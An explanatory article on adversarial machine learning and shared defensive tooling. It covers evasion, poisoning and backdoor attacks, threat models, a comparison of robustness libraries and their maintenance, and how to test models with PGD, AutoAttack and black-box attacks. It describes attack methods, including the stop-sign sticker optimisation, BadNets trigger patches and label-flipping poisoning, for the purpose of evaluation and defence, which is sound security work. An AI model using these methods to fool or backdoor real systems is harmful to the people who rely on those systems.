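# Shared security tools for machine learning: choosing, using and distributing them

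## The attacks, and the idea of sharing tools against them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from data. Developers give a training algorithm many examples, such as photographs of road signs labelled with the signs' names, and the algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers, the model's parameters, until the model's answers agree with the labels. The model can then name signs in new photographs. An attacker can interfere with the training examples or with the inputs the model receives in use.

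Attacks on machine learning predate today's neural networks. By 2004 researchers had found inputs that fooled the simple classifiers in spam filters, and in 2006 others corrupted the training of a system that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms. This history comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks and defences published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2. The taxonomy is meant to provide a common vocabulary, since security staff and machine-learning engineers often use different words for the same thing. The guidance is voluntary. In June 2025, NIST noted on the publication's web page that there is an error on the page where the index of attack types begins, which matters to anyone citing the attack codes. NIST may correct it in a later revision.

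The taxonomy separates predictive systems, which sort or score inputs, from generative systems, which produce text or images. Evasion, poisoning and backdoors are easiest to understand in predictive systems. Generative systems also face other attacks, such as prompt injection, in which hostile text is mixed with a developer's instructions.

### Evasion: an altered road sign

An evasion attack changes the input and leaves the model as it is. For a model f and an input x with right answer y, an adversarial example is a changed input x′, close to x, for which f(x′) ≠ y. In a targeted attack, the attacker also picks the wrong answer, y\*, and needs f(x′) = y\*. Tests usually define "close" by a perturbation budget ε, the largest change they allow: ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. One common way to measure the change is to take the largest change to any single pixel, and another is to take the square root of the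 sum of all the squared pixel changes.

The best-known physical case is a stop sign. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, set out to fool a road-sign classifier by changing only the sign itself, because a real attacker cannot control the background, the weather or the angle of the camera. They searched for a pattern of colour changes δ that minimises

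λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E[ J( f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y\* ) ]

M is a mask that confines the pattern to chosen patches of the sign. The first term keeps the pattern small, and λ sets the weight of that term. NPS penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. In the last term, J measures how far the model's answer is from the one the attacker wants, and E averages that error over many pictures xᵢ of the sign. Some are real photographs from various distances and angles, and others are artificial variations in cropping and brightness. Tᵢ turns and stretches the pattern to fit each picture. The averaging matters most in practice because a pattern tuned to a single photograph may stop working when the camera moves.

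The result was a set of black and white stickers that resembled graffiti. With the stickers on the stop sign, the classifier labeled it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in 100% of the laboratory images and 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. Against a second classifier, sticker attacks worked in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the video frames.

These figures describe two classifiers that Eykholt and colleagues built themselves and whose internals they knew. Both received pictures already cropped to the sign, so neither had to find it in a street scene. A car on the market is a harder target. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) presents the first large-scale measurement of such attacks on commercial systems, and reports that these systems commonly hold a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. One correct detection is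 therefore enough to defeat an attack meant to hide a sign. The same memory presumably helps an attacker who wants a false sign to appear, so in both cases the success rate against a classifier can differ from the rate against the whole product.

### Poisoning: mislabelled training images

A poisoning attack takes place during training. Its simplest form is label flipping, in which the attacker supplies training examples with wrong labels. Suppose a company collects photographs of road signs from the public, and someone submits several hundred pictures of stop signs under the label "speed limit". The training algorithm has nothing to check the labels against, so it fits the model to the false labels along with the true ones.

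How much data an attacker must corrupt depends on the aim. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker who wants to ruin a model's overall accuracy may need to corrupt a large percentage of the data, and the developer will usually notice because the ordinary performance figures drop. An attacker who wants to change the answer for a few chosen inputs can succeed with a handful of wrong labels, which barely change the overall figures.

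An attacker can sometimes poison training data without controlling the labels. Makers of malware detectors, for example, often collect files from services that accept submissions from anyone, then label them with existing antivirus products. An attacker can submit files but cannot choose their labels, and researchers have built poisoning attacks that work under that restriction. In an early attack on spam filters, the attackers sent spam padded with long runs of words from legitimate email. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and began to block real messages. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that even an attacker with limited funds could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use for training.

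Some poisoning attacks change the model's parameters directly instead of altering the training data. This can happen when a supplier provides a finished model, or when many parties train one model together and each sends updates.

### Backdoors: a trigger patch

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The standard example is BadNets, which Gu and colleagues published in 2017. They added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a class they chose. The model learned to put any image with the patch into that class, whatever else the image showed. Later researchers used physical objects as triggers, including sunglasses and earrings in attacks on face recognition.

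A backdoor usually requires the attacker to act twice, once to corrupt the training and once to present the trigger, but the resulting fault is very hard to notice. A good trigger is rare in normal use, so the developer's test images do not contain it and the model performs well on them. Some backdoors also survive when a second developer adapts the model by training its last few layers further on clean data, which is a common practice.

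### Threat models

We can judge whether a model is secure only after specifying the attacker. A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals by the kind of harm. An availability attack makes the system useless to others, an integrity attack makes it give answers that suit the attacker, and a privacy attack extracts information about the training data or the model. They also list what an attacker may control: training data, model parameters, the inputs at the time of use, the source code of the learning algorithm, or only the queries sent to the model. The list includes the case in which the attacker cannot choose the labels.

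Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model's internals and can calculate exactly how each pixel affects the answer. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send queries and read the replies. Grey-box attacks lie between the two. Lack of access protects a model less than it may seem to, since recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier. An attacker can also train a substitute model, use white-box methods to find adversarial examples for it, and try them on the real target, where they often work.

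White-box tests are still the usual starting point, though few real attackers have such access. Eykholt and colleagues used them because someone could reconstruct a close copy of a car's model by reverse engineering, and because a defence should hold against a strong opponent. Testers risk covering only the attackers who are convenient to simulate. A test that allows only invisible changes would never have produced the stickers on the stop sign, which anyone can see. Vassilev and colleagues also describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using optimisation.

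### Why ordinary security tools miss these faults

A conventional vulnerability is usually a mistake in code. For example, a program may copy more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, and an attacker can use the overflow to run commands. Security tools look for such mistakes by comparing source code with known error patterns, checking a program's components against lists of known flaws, or feeding the program malformed inputs until it crashes, which is called fuzzing.

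None of this would have flagged the road-sign classifier. The photograph of the stickered sign was a valid image file, the arithmetic ran correctly, and the program returned one of its permitted answers without crashing. The fault lay in the function that the parameters encode, which can be open to attack even when the code has no bugs. No programmer wrote that function, and no one can review it line by line.

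Ordinary accuracy tests miss the fault as well. The two classifiers in the stop-sign experiments scored 91% and 95.7% on their standard test sets, but those tests didn't measure how a few stickers would affect them. Developers mostly can't prove that a model is secure, either. Much of modern cryptography rests on formal proofs of security under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that the widely used learning algorithms have no equivalent. Developers adopt most defences because they appear to work, and a new attack can defeat them.

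Machine-learning systems still need conventional security. Their software has memory errors like any other software, and an attacker who can alter an open-source library can tamper with training without touching the data. Access controls on a training set make poisoning harder. Conventional security protects the software and data around the model, but the model itself must be tested separately.

### The 2018 proposal

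The idea of building such tests and handing them out widely has an early statement in a proposal of February 2018. It grew out of a workshop at the University of Oxford a year earlier, where specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism discussed how criminals and states might misuse AI. The proposal took the form of a question: which tools, if any, should people develop and distribute so that testing AI systems for common security problems becomes standard? It sat in a list of practices that AI developers might borrow from computer security, beside red teaming (hiring people to attack one's own system) and the confidential reporting of vulnerabilities. An appendix suggested four sorts of tool:

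- automatic generation of adversarial data
- tools for analysing classification errors
- automatic detection of attempts to copy a model remotely, or to probe it for weaknesses
- automatic suggestions for making a model more robust

The comparison with computer security covered habits as well as techniques. Tools for writing and releasing software had gradually added security functions such as testing, fuzzing and anomaly detection, so programmers now use these functions in their ordinary work. The hope was that AI developers would also come to use security tools routinely. Generating adversarial data closely resembles fuzzing, and watching for attempts to copy a model closely resembles watching a network for intruders.

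The comparison is weakest when it comes to repair. A programmer can trace a crash found by fuzzing to a line of code and remove the fault by correcting it, but an adversarial example can't be traced to a line. Developers can retrain the model to resist that input and still find that it fails on a slightly different one. The 2018 proposal acknowledged this gap and left open what would count as a patch for an AI system.

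The argument for distributing tools came from a worry that some people and organisations would go without them. Large companies and governments can pay for their own defences, but small firms, poorer states and individuals need protection that is built into common products or costs very little. Technology giants can supply it, as they did with spam filters, though this increases dependence on them. Non-profit organisations can give it away, as Mozilla does with the Firefox browser. Governments sometimes do so too. The British signals intelligence agency GCHQ released CyberChef, a data-analysis tool, and its Canadian counterpart released Assemblyline. These approaches work best when one tool covers many attacks, because costs rise if each attack needs its own defence.

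### The kinds of tool

The tools now fall into roughly six kinds, though a single product may combine several. One example is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a Python library begun at IBM. Two measures recur in the tools' output. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs a model still classifies correctly under the attacks tried, and attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the result the attacker wanted. File scanners, the kind closest to conventional security software, look for hidden commands in a saved model, but a file without any can still contain a backdoored model.

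| Kind of tool | What it takes in | What it gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Attack and defence library | A model, test inputs with their right answers, and a choice of attack and perturbation budget | Adversarial examples and robust accuracy; with the defence functions, a hardened model |
| Testbed | Models, data, attacks and defences, with a fixed description of the run | Measurements that another team can repeat and compare |
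| Data and model checker | A training set or a trained model | Suspect training examples, or a judgement on whether the model has a backdoor, sometimes with a reconstruction of the trigger |
| Language-model scanner | Access to a language model or an application built on one, and a collection of attack prompts | The prompts that worked, and an attack success rate for each type |
| Runtime filter | Each request and reply in a live application | A decision to pass, block or alter the text |
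| File scanner | A saved model file, before anyone loads it | A warning if the file contains code that could run on loading |

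## Choosing a library that fits and is still maintained

To test a trained model, developers usually start with an attack and defence library. Most are free Python packages, but each works with only some kinds of model, and many have had no updates for years. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 28 such tools and measures how long their developers kept working on them.

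### Matching the library to the model

The kind of data a model receives narrows the choice of library most. An attack on an image can change every pixel by an amount too small to see. Text can't be changed that gradually, so an attack on it has to swap words or letters while keeping the meaning, which takes different code. An attack on tabular data has to keep the values plausible. For example, a loan applicant can misstate an income but can't enter a negative age.

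More tools target neural networks than any other kind of model. Owotogbe and colleagues found that 46.4% of the tools target deep learning, 17.9% traditional machine learning, 14.3% natural language processing and 10.7% large language models. They found only one tool each for graph data, models that combine images with text, and federated learning, in which many parties train one model together.

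The framework is the software in which the developer built the model, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow. A white-box attack needs the gradient, a set of numbers showing how much each part of the input affects the model's error. The framework computes the gradient, so the library needs code that connects to it. Torchattacks works only with PyTorch, while Foolbox works with PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX. ART supports the most frameworks of the libraries compared here. PyPI's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) v1.20*, the project's page on the main Python package index, also lists scikit-learn, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, which developers often use for tabular data. The framework matters much less in a black-box attack, which needs only the model's outputs.

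The 28 tools offer far fewer options for poisoning than for evasion. Evasion makes up 89.1% of the attacks they support, and poisoning, backdoors and model extraction (copying a model by querying it) make up most of the rest. ART covers evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference attacks (recovering information about the training data).

Many libraries contain attacks but no defences, which is enough for a team that only wants to measure a model's weakness. A team that also wants to harden the model can write its own training loop around an attack library, but ready-made defences save work and make it easier to compare methods. The table below compares eight libraries, using counts, dates and statuses from Owotogbe and colleagues.

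| Library | Suited to | Attacks | Defences | Last commit | State on 21 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | Neural networks and conventional models; images, tables, audio and video; many frameworks | 74 | 37 | 2025 | Active |
| Foolbox | Neural networks in PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX | 55 | 0 | 2024 | Inactive |
| CleverHans | Research on attacks and defences, and benchmarks of both | 18 | 1 | 2023 | Inactive |
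| TextAttack | Language models and text classifiers; also generates extra training data | 16 | 0 | 2025 | Inactive |
| Torchattacks | Models in PyTorch | 34 | 0 | 2023 | Inactive |
| Counterfit | Evaluation of finished models; from Microsoft | 82 | 0 | 2025 | Inactive |
| SecML-Torch | Deep-learning models in PyTorch | 5 | 0 | 2025 | Active |
| LLMart | Large language models; from Intel Labs | 6 | 0 | 2025 | Active |

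The attack counts are only a rough guide. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation lists projected gradient descent, a standard white-box attack, four times, once in a general form and once each for NumPy, PyTorch and TensorFlow 2. A library with five well-chosen attacks may test an image classifier more severely than one with fifty weak or overlapping ones.

ART is the natural choice for tabular data, for poisoning, and for teams that want attacks and defences in one package. TextAttack suits text classifiers better, and LLMart was built for large language models. The choice is less clear for an image classifier in PyTorch, because Foolbox and Torchattacks offer many more attacks than SecML-Torch, but only SecML-Torch was still under active development in January 2026.

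### How ART connects models, attacks and defences

ART can cover so many frameworks because its attacks access each model through a wrapper, an object that gives every model the same set of functions. The developer puts the model inside a wrapper (an "estimator" in ART's terms) before running an attack. The library has different wrappers for different frameworks and tasks, including PyTorch classifiers, scikit-learn decision trees, object detectors and speech recognisers.

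To wrap a PyTorch classifier, the developer supplies the model, the shape of its inputs, the number of classes and the loss function, which measures the model's error. The developer can also state the permitted range of input values, so that an attack doesn't produce impossible pixels. The wrapper then has three functions, which return predictions, return the gradient of the loss and train the model further. A TensorFlow wrapper has the same three functions with different code inside them.

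Attack code calls these functions. In projected gradient descent, the attack obtains the gradient from the wrapper, moves the input a small step in the direction that increases the error, brings it back within the perturbation budget if necessary, and repeats. The steps are the same whichever framework computed the gradient. With a common interface, connecting 50 attacks to eight frameworks takes roughly 58 pieces of code, one for each attack and one for each framework, instead of the 400 needed to connect each pair separately.

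Defences and metrics use the same interface. A developer can put JPEG compression, which discards fine detail from an image, inside the wrapper, so that any attack runs against the defended model. Adversarial training takes a wrapped model and an attack, and trains the model on the adversarial examples the attack produces. A metric takes a wrapped model and some data and returns a score. The developer can therefore change the attack or the defence without changing the rest of the test.

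ART also has a wrapper for models that the developer can only query, such as those behind a commercial web service. The developer writes a function that sends an input to the service and returns the answer, and black-box attacks call that function. For physical attacks, the library includes random rotations, brightness changes, noise and zoom blur. An attack can average over these variations, much as the stop-sign sticker attack averaged over many photographs.

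Support for conventional models came later than support for neural networks. IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* explains that version 1.0 of the library added support for conventional models and tabular data mainly to help companies, whose data is often in tables.

The common interface has limits. A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no thresholds, so a tiny change to the input usually leaves its answer the same and there is no useful gradient. Gradient attacks therefore don't work on it, and the developer has to use a black-box attack or the one ART provides specifically for decision trees. Other parts of the library support only one framework. According to the documentation, the TRADES form of adversarial training works only with PyTorch, and one attack on malware detectors works only with TensorFlow. Even if ART supports its framework, a team should check that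 the attack or defence it needs works with its model.

### How long these libraries last

A library that works today may break with the next release of PyTorch. Framework developers rename and remove functions, and someone has to update the library to match. New attacks also appear, and a library without them can overestimate a model's robust accuracy. This problem is harder to notice than a broken import because the old attacks still run and produce a figure.

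Owotogbe and colleagues investigated how many projects keep up this work. They began with 11 tools from a comparison that Agarwal and Nene published in 2025, including ART, Foolbox and CleverHans. They then searched GitHub using 43 terms drawn from those projects' descriptions and code. For each term, they took up to ten of the most popular Python projects and up to ten results from a code search, which gave 334 new candidates. They kept only reusable, open-source software for testing robustness, with enough documentation to show what it did. This excluded tutorials, loose scripts and code written to reproduce a single paper. Only 17 candidates qualified, bringing the total to 28.

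The paper then classified each project by its most recent commit, or saved change to the code. A project was active if its default branch, normally the main version of the code, had received a commit in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. It was inactive if it had not, and archived if its owner had made it read-only. Five projects were active, 22 were inactive and one was archived. The active ones were ART, SecML-Torch, LLMart, ASTRA-RL and SecML-Malware, which tests detectors of Windows malware. The archived one was PromptBench, a Microsoft library for testing language models that had gained 1,386 GitHub stars in 2023 alone.

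A 180-day limit is strict for software that may be finished, and a longer one would have counted some of the inactive projects as active. TextAttack and Counterfit, for instance, received their last commits in 2025, before the late-July cut-off. But 12 of the 22 inactive projects had received no commit since the end of 2023, so they would have counted as inactive even under a two-year limit.

The study also estimated how long a project stays active. Five projects were still active and so had no end date. Leaving them out would have made the typical lifespan look too short, so the authors used the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. The estimated share of projects still active at age t is

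S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), taken over every age tᵢ ≤ t at which a project became inactive.

Here dᵢ is the number of projects that became inactive at age tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number still active and under observation just before then. An active project counts towards nᵢ up to the age it had reached in January 2026, then drops out of the calculation. The calculation covers 27 projects and excludes PromptBench, because archiving is a deliberate decision by the owner.

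The median time to inactivity was 40.63 months, or about 3.4 years. An estimated 92.44% of projects were still active after one year and 30.42% after five. The paper also gives lower estimates without explaining them, with a median of 34.7 months and 25.5% of projects still active after five years. The medians differ by almost exactly 180 days, so the lower estimates probably treat a project as ending at its last commit, and the higher ones 180 days later, after no further commits. Either way, about half the projects had stopped changing within three years of their first commit.

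The authors suggest that some projects stop when the research behind them ends. This is plausible, since 22 of the 28 came from universities and 20 had an associated research paper, but they did not test it. Other projects may have stopped because they already did what their developers wanted.

A library counted as inactive may still work well, and its developers may be maintaining it in a separate branch or a private copy. The sample covers only Python projects on GitHub, and the search favoured popular ones, so it may have missed new or specialised tools. The estimates are less certain for older projects, because few had been running for more than five years.

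The date of a library's last commit is a better sign of maintenance than its GitHub stars. Stars show that people were interested in a project, and it keeps them after development stops. CleverHans had 6,402 stars, the most in the study, and gained 221 of them in 2025, although its last commit was in 2023. Stars do not measure use either, since a company can run a library every day without leaving a public trace on GitHub.

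### ART's state in 2026

ART was active in January 2026, but development appears to have slowed or stopped since. In June 2026 the latest release was version 1.20.1, from 7 July 2025, according to pepy.tech's download statistics page, *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*. On 9 June 2026, OpenTrain's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, a page that tracks code for research papers, listed the last push to the project as 12 December 2025. In May, beam's *Is Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox still actively maintained?* (2026) listed the last commit as 13 November 2025. These dates may both be right, because developers can push changes to branches other than the main one.

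Under the study's rule, ART would have become inactive around 12 May 2026 going by beam's date, or around 10 June going by OpenTrain's, unless a maintainer has added a commit since. The list of 28 projects would then have no active broad library, because the other four tools that were active in January have no defences and no more than 15 attacks each.

The tracking sites label similar evidence very differently. OpenTrain marked ART as "recently updated" and recommended it as the strongest maintained version of the code, while beam classified it as "dying". A developer can learn more from the dates of the last release and commit than from either label.

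ART also seems to depend on very few people. LFX Insights' *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, an undated page from the Linux Foundation's project-tracking service, counted three active maintainers and gave a median response time of 30 days. ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / Trusted-AI / adversarial-robustness-toolbox issue stats* also listed three, one of whom made 12 of the 17 contributions it counted. Owotogbe and colleagues found that ART's maintainers took an average of 173 days to close an issue (a fault report or change request). The other four active projects all averaged less than 52 days, although some of them had closed very few issues, while ART had closed 903.

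ART still gets many downloads. pepy.tech counted 27,716 in 30 days, but this includes downloads by automated systems that fetch a fresh copy each time they test other software, so the number of people using ART is unknown.

The version matters as well. NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* records that this release added support for newer YOLO object detectors and removed support for TensorFlow 1 and MXNet. ART's documentation still listed both frameworks, so a team could install the current version and find that it no longer works with their TensorFlow 1 model. An older version would solve that problem but might lack later fixes. NVD's *CVE-2026-31228 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in ART up to 1.20.1 that can let an attacker run code, so the newest version is affected too.

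### Using a library that no longer changes

An inactive library can still be the best choice, particularly if it contains an attack that the active ones lack. The main precaution is to keep it in a separate software environment with fixed versions of Python, the framework and every other package, so that an update elsewhere can't break it. Before testing the real model, the developer should run the library on a small model with published results. If the robust accuracy is close to the published figure, the old code probably still works as intended.

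Owotogbe and colleagues recommend that teams record the library's exact version or commit, the framework version, the test settings, and whether the project was active at the time. Teams should also record when they checked this and how they defined "active", because a project's state can change within months. For a test that supports a safety or compliance decision, they advise keeping a copy of the whole environment so that another team can repeat the test even if the original project disappears.

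## Testing a model with adversarial inputs

A test with adversarial examples measures how often an attacker could make a model give a wrong answer. The tester takes the attacker's place, runs attacks from a library such as ART or Foolbox on a sample of inputs, and counts how many the model still classifies correctly. The procedure has six steps:

1. State the threat model.
2. Set the perturbation budget.
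3. Measure clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly.
4. Run several different attacks on the same inputs.
5. Count an input as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack.
6. Check that the attacks worked.

An attack can fail because the model resisted it, or because the attack was weak or coded incorrectly. The robust accuracy looks the same in either case, so the final check is necessary.

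### Setting the terms of the test

The threat model determines which attacks belong in the test. If the model's parameters are public, attackers can compute gradients, so the test needs white-box attacks. If attackers see only the final answers from a web service, attacks that use only those answers show what they could do today, and white-box attacks show what they could do with a copy of the model. The tester also chooses between targeted attacks and untargeted ones, which succeed if the model gives any wrong answer. Testers usually use untargeted attacks for an overall figure because they give the attacker more ways to succeed. Chat systems need a different procedure, since no simple limit describes how far an attacker may change a prompt.

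Testers usually write the budget for images as a fraction of 255, because each colour value in an ordinary image file runs from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every value by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. Researchers use 8/255 by convention for small images, but it has no special meaning for a factory camera or a medical scanner. For those devices, the tester should work out what an attacker could change without anyone noticing, or could physically change at all, and fix the budget before seeing any results.

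*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attack may do well at one budget and poorly at another. Testers can therefore repeat the test at several budgets and plot robust accuracy against ε. The curve starts at the clean accuracy, where ε is zero, and should fall to zero as the budget grows.

The kind of change made to the input also affects the results. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), an independent researcher's preprint that reviews work on these tests, describes an experiment by Dai and colleagues with 16 models and nine attacks, each at 20 strengths. Under the worst combination, the models did worse than random guessing, although their average results were much better.

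Clean accuracy is the baseline. An input that the model gets wrong without any attack also counts against robust accuracy, since an attacker could submit it unchanged. Measuring clean accuracy also catches a common set-up mistake that would make any attack result worthless. If the developer reports 94% and the tester gets 70%, the test code is probably feeding the model images in the wrong format, for example with values from 0 to 255 where the model expects 0 to 1.

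### Projected gradient descent

Most white-box tests use some form of projected gradient descent (PGD). Let J(x, y) be the model's error on input x with correct answer y. The attacker wants a perturbation δ that makes J(x + δ, y) as large as possible, while changing no pixel value by more than ε and keeping every value between 0 and 1.

No formula gives the best δ for a neural network, so the attack uses an approximation that holds for small changes. If g is the gradient of the error and d is a small step, then

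J(x + d, y) ≈ J(x, y) + Σ gᵢdᵢ

Suppose the step may change each pixel value by at most α. The term gᵢdᵢ is largest when dᵢ is +α for a positive gᵢ and −α for a negative one, so the best step is d = α · sign(g). This step raises the estimated error by α · Σ|gᵢ|. Invisible changes can fool a model because this sum combines many small effects. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, contains 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and the attack moves nearly all of them in the direction that increases the error.

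The approximation becomes unreliable further from the starting point. The attack therefore takes a small step, computes the gradient again at the new image, and takes another. After several steps the total change may exceed the budget, so each step ends with a projection, Proj, that moves the image to the nearest permitted one:

x(t+1) = Proj[ x(t) + α · sign(∇J(x(t), y)) ]

The projection is simple when the limit applies to each pixel value. Suppose a value starts at 100 on the 0–255 scale, with ε = 8 and α = 2. If the gradient stays positive, the value rises to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The fifth step would bring it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient then turns negative, the value drops to 106.

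If the budget ε limits the square root of the summed squared changes, the same reasoning gives a step of α · g/‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient g. If the perturbation is then longer than ε, the projection scales the whole perturbation down to length ε. The method's name includes "descent" because increasing the error is the same as decreasing its negative.

Testers usually run the attack from several random points inside the budget, since a single run can stall where every small step lowers the error. They also need a suitable step size. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks, and none of the attacks that ranked first used a fixed step size. Nearly all of the best ones also removed the effect of the gradient's size, as the sign function does. This keeps the attack moving when the gradient is tiny, but if the gradient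 is exactly zero, its sign is also zero and the attack stays where it is.

### Running several attacks

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning by the tester:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Its measure of error is cross-entropy, the one developers normally use in training.
- APGD-DLR works the same way but uses the "difference of logits ratio", which compares the model's raw score for the right answer with its best score for a wrong one and divides by the spread between the scores. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, whereas it can reduce the gradient of cross-entropy to almost nothing.
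- FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. The attack succeeds if that perturbation fits the budget.
- Square is a black-box attack. It changes randomly chosen square patches and keeps the changes that increase the error.

Talluri reports that Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 defended models. In all but one case, they measured lower robust accuracy than the earlier evaluations had, often by more than 10 percentage points.

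AutoAttack saves time by passing to each new attack only the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), the guide to a public leaderboard of robust models, gives an example with 50 images, 46 of which the model classified correctly before any attack. Foolbox's PGD left 29 correct, or 58%. APGD-CE left 27, and APGD-DLR then fooled the model on one of those, lowering robust accuracy to 52%. That run used only two of AutoAttack's four attacks.

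The rule about surviving every attack can change the result considerably. As an illustration, suppose a tester runs attacks A and B on the same 1,000 inputs:

| | Correct under B | Wrong under B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct under A | 440 | 170 | 610 |
| Wrong under A | 40 | 350 | 390 |
| Total | 480 | 520 | 1,000 |

Robust accuracy is 440 out of 1,000, or 44%. Attack A alone gives 61% and attack B alone gives 48%. B is the stronger attack, but A fools the model on 40 inputs that B misses, and a real attacker could try both on each input. Averaging the two results would give 54.5%, which overstates the model's robustness to such an attacker.

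The 44% robust accuracy was measured on a sample of 1,000 inputs, so it has a sampling error. The standard error is √(0.44 × 0.56 / 1,000) = 0.0157, and 1.96 times that gives a 95% margin of about 3 percentage points. Robust accuracy against these two attacks is probably between 41% and 47% for inputs of this kind. Halving the margin would take four times as many inputs.

The margin doesn't account for attacks that the tester left out. A third attack could lower the 44% but never raise it, so robust accuracy is an upper limit on how well the model resists attack within the budget.

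Attack success rates need a stated denominator. If the model in the example classified 920 inputs correctly before the attacks, the attacks fooled it on 480 of those, a success rate of 52%. Someone who counts every wrong answer out of all 1,000 inputs would report 56% for the same test.

### When black-box attacks are needed

Testers need black-box attacks when they can't compute a useful gradient, as with decision trees or a service run by another company. They can also use them to check the results of white-box attacks, which is why AutoAttack includes Square Attack.

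The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation lists several attacks that only query the model. Square and the Zeroth-Order Optimization (ZOO) attack need the model's scores, while the Boundary and HopSkipJump attacks need only its final answer. HopSkipJump starts from an input that the model already gets wrong and moves it towards the original until the answer is about to change. It then sends many slightly different inputs to estimate the direction of the boundary between the wrong and right answers, and uses that estimate to get closer to the original. Since every input is a query, the threat model should specify how many queries an attacker could make before someone notices.

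A black-box attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model's strength. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested a network intrusion detector built with CatBoost, a decision-tree library. The detector classified 99.3% of 1,000 sample records correctly. ZOO changed none of its answers, so a tester who used only that attack would have reported a robust accuracy of 99.3%. Accuracy fell to 57.3% under HopSkipJump, with restrictions to keep the records valid, and to 11.3% under A2PM, an attack that follows the patterns in valid records.

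ZOO probably failed because it estimates the gradient from the effect of very small changes, which rarely alter a decision tree's answer.

### Keeping tabular data valid

An image attack run on a table without restrictions can produce impossible records. Against the intrusion detector, the original HopSkipJump changed the model's answer on 81.8% of the records, compared with 42.9% for the restricted version, but most of its altered records were impossible. The table had a column for each possible connection state, with a 1 in the column for the actual state and a 0 in the others. HopSkipJump put values as high as 247,739 in those columns.

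AURORA, the tool that Silva and colleagues built for this test, rounds whole-number fields such as byte counts and allows exactly one state per record. These rules treat each field separately, but some fields depend on others. A connection reset, for instance, exists in TCP but not in UDP. If an attack changes a record's protocol from TCP to UDP and leaves its state as "reset", both fields hold permitted values, yet no network could produce the record. Silva and colleagues leave such dependencies to future work.

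The limit on realistic changes is also generous. AURORA counts a changed category as a distance of 2, and the limit for this table was about 4, so an attack could change both the protocol and the state of a connection and still pass. The typical record altered by the restricted HopSkipJump had a distance of 4.0, the same as changing both fields would give. Some of the successes counted in the 42.9% may therefore be records that no attacker could send.

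A tester needs someone who knows the data to specify which fields an attacker controls, which values each field can take, and how the fields relate. In a loan application, for example, the monthly payment is calculated from the amount, the interest rate and the term, so an attack that changes the amount must also recalculate the payment. Similarly, an applicant can't have worked for more years than they have lived. A record that breaks any of these rules counts as a failed attempt, even if the model's output for it is badly wrong.

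The attack should apply the rules at every step. In PGD, Proj therefore has to return a record that is both valid and within the budget. Silva and colleagues repaired the records only after each attack had finished, and some repaired records no longer received the answer the attacker wanted. They suggest building the rules into the attacks instead, which would probably produce more valid adversarial examples.

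AURORA also gives the model a score from 0 to 100. Averaged over the attacks suited to tables, the detector scored 65, which AURORA labels "robust". With only the most effective attack for each goal, it scored 13, or "not robust". The average was higher partly because it included ZOO, which had found nothing. With the unrestricted attacks, the two scores were 83 and 73, because AURORA gives little weight to impossible records. Silva and colleagues warn that someone who tested only with unrestricted attacks could wrongly judge the model robust.

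### How a weak test gives false comfort

Published defences have failed in the same way. *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, an early version of the RobustBench leaderboard with entries up to November 2020, lists four defences with robust accuracy between 0% and 1.35% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Their clean accuracy was between 89% and 94%, so nothing would have seemed wrong in ordinary use. Two had appeared at major conferences. A developer who adopted one would have gained almost nothing over an undefended model, which scored 0%, and might have dropped other precautions as a result.

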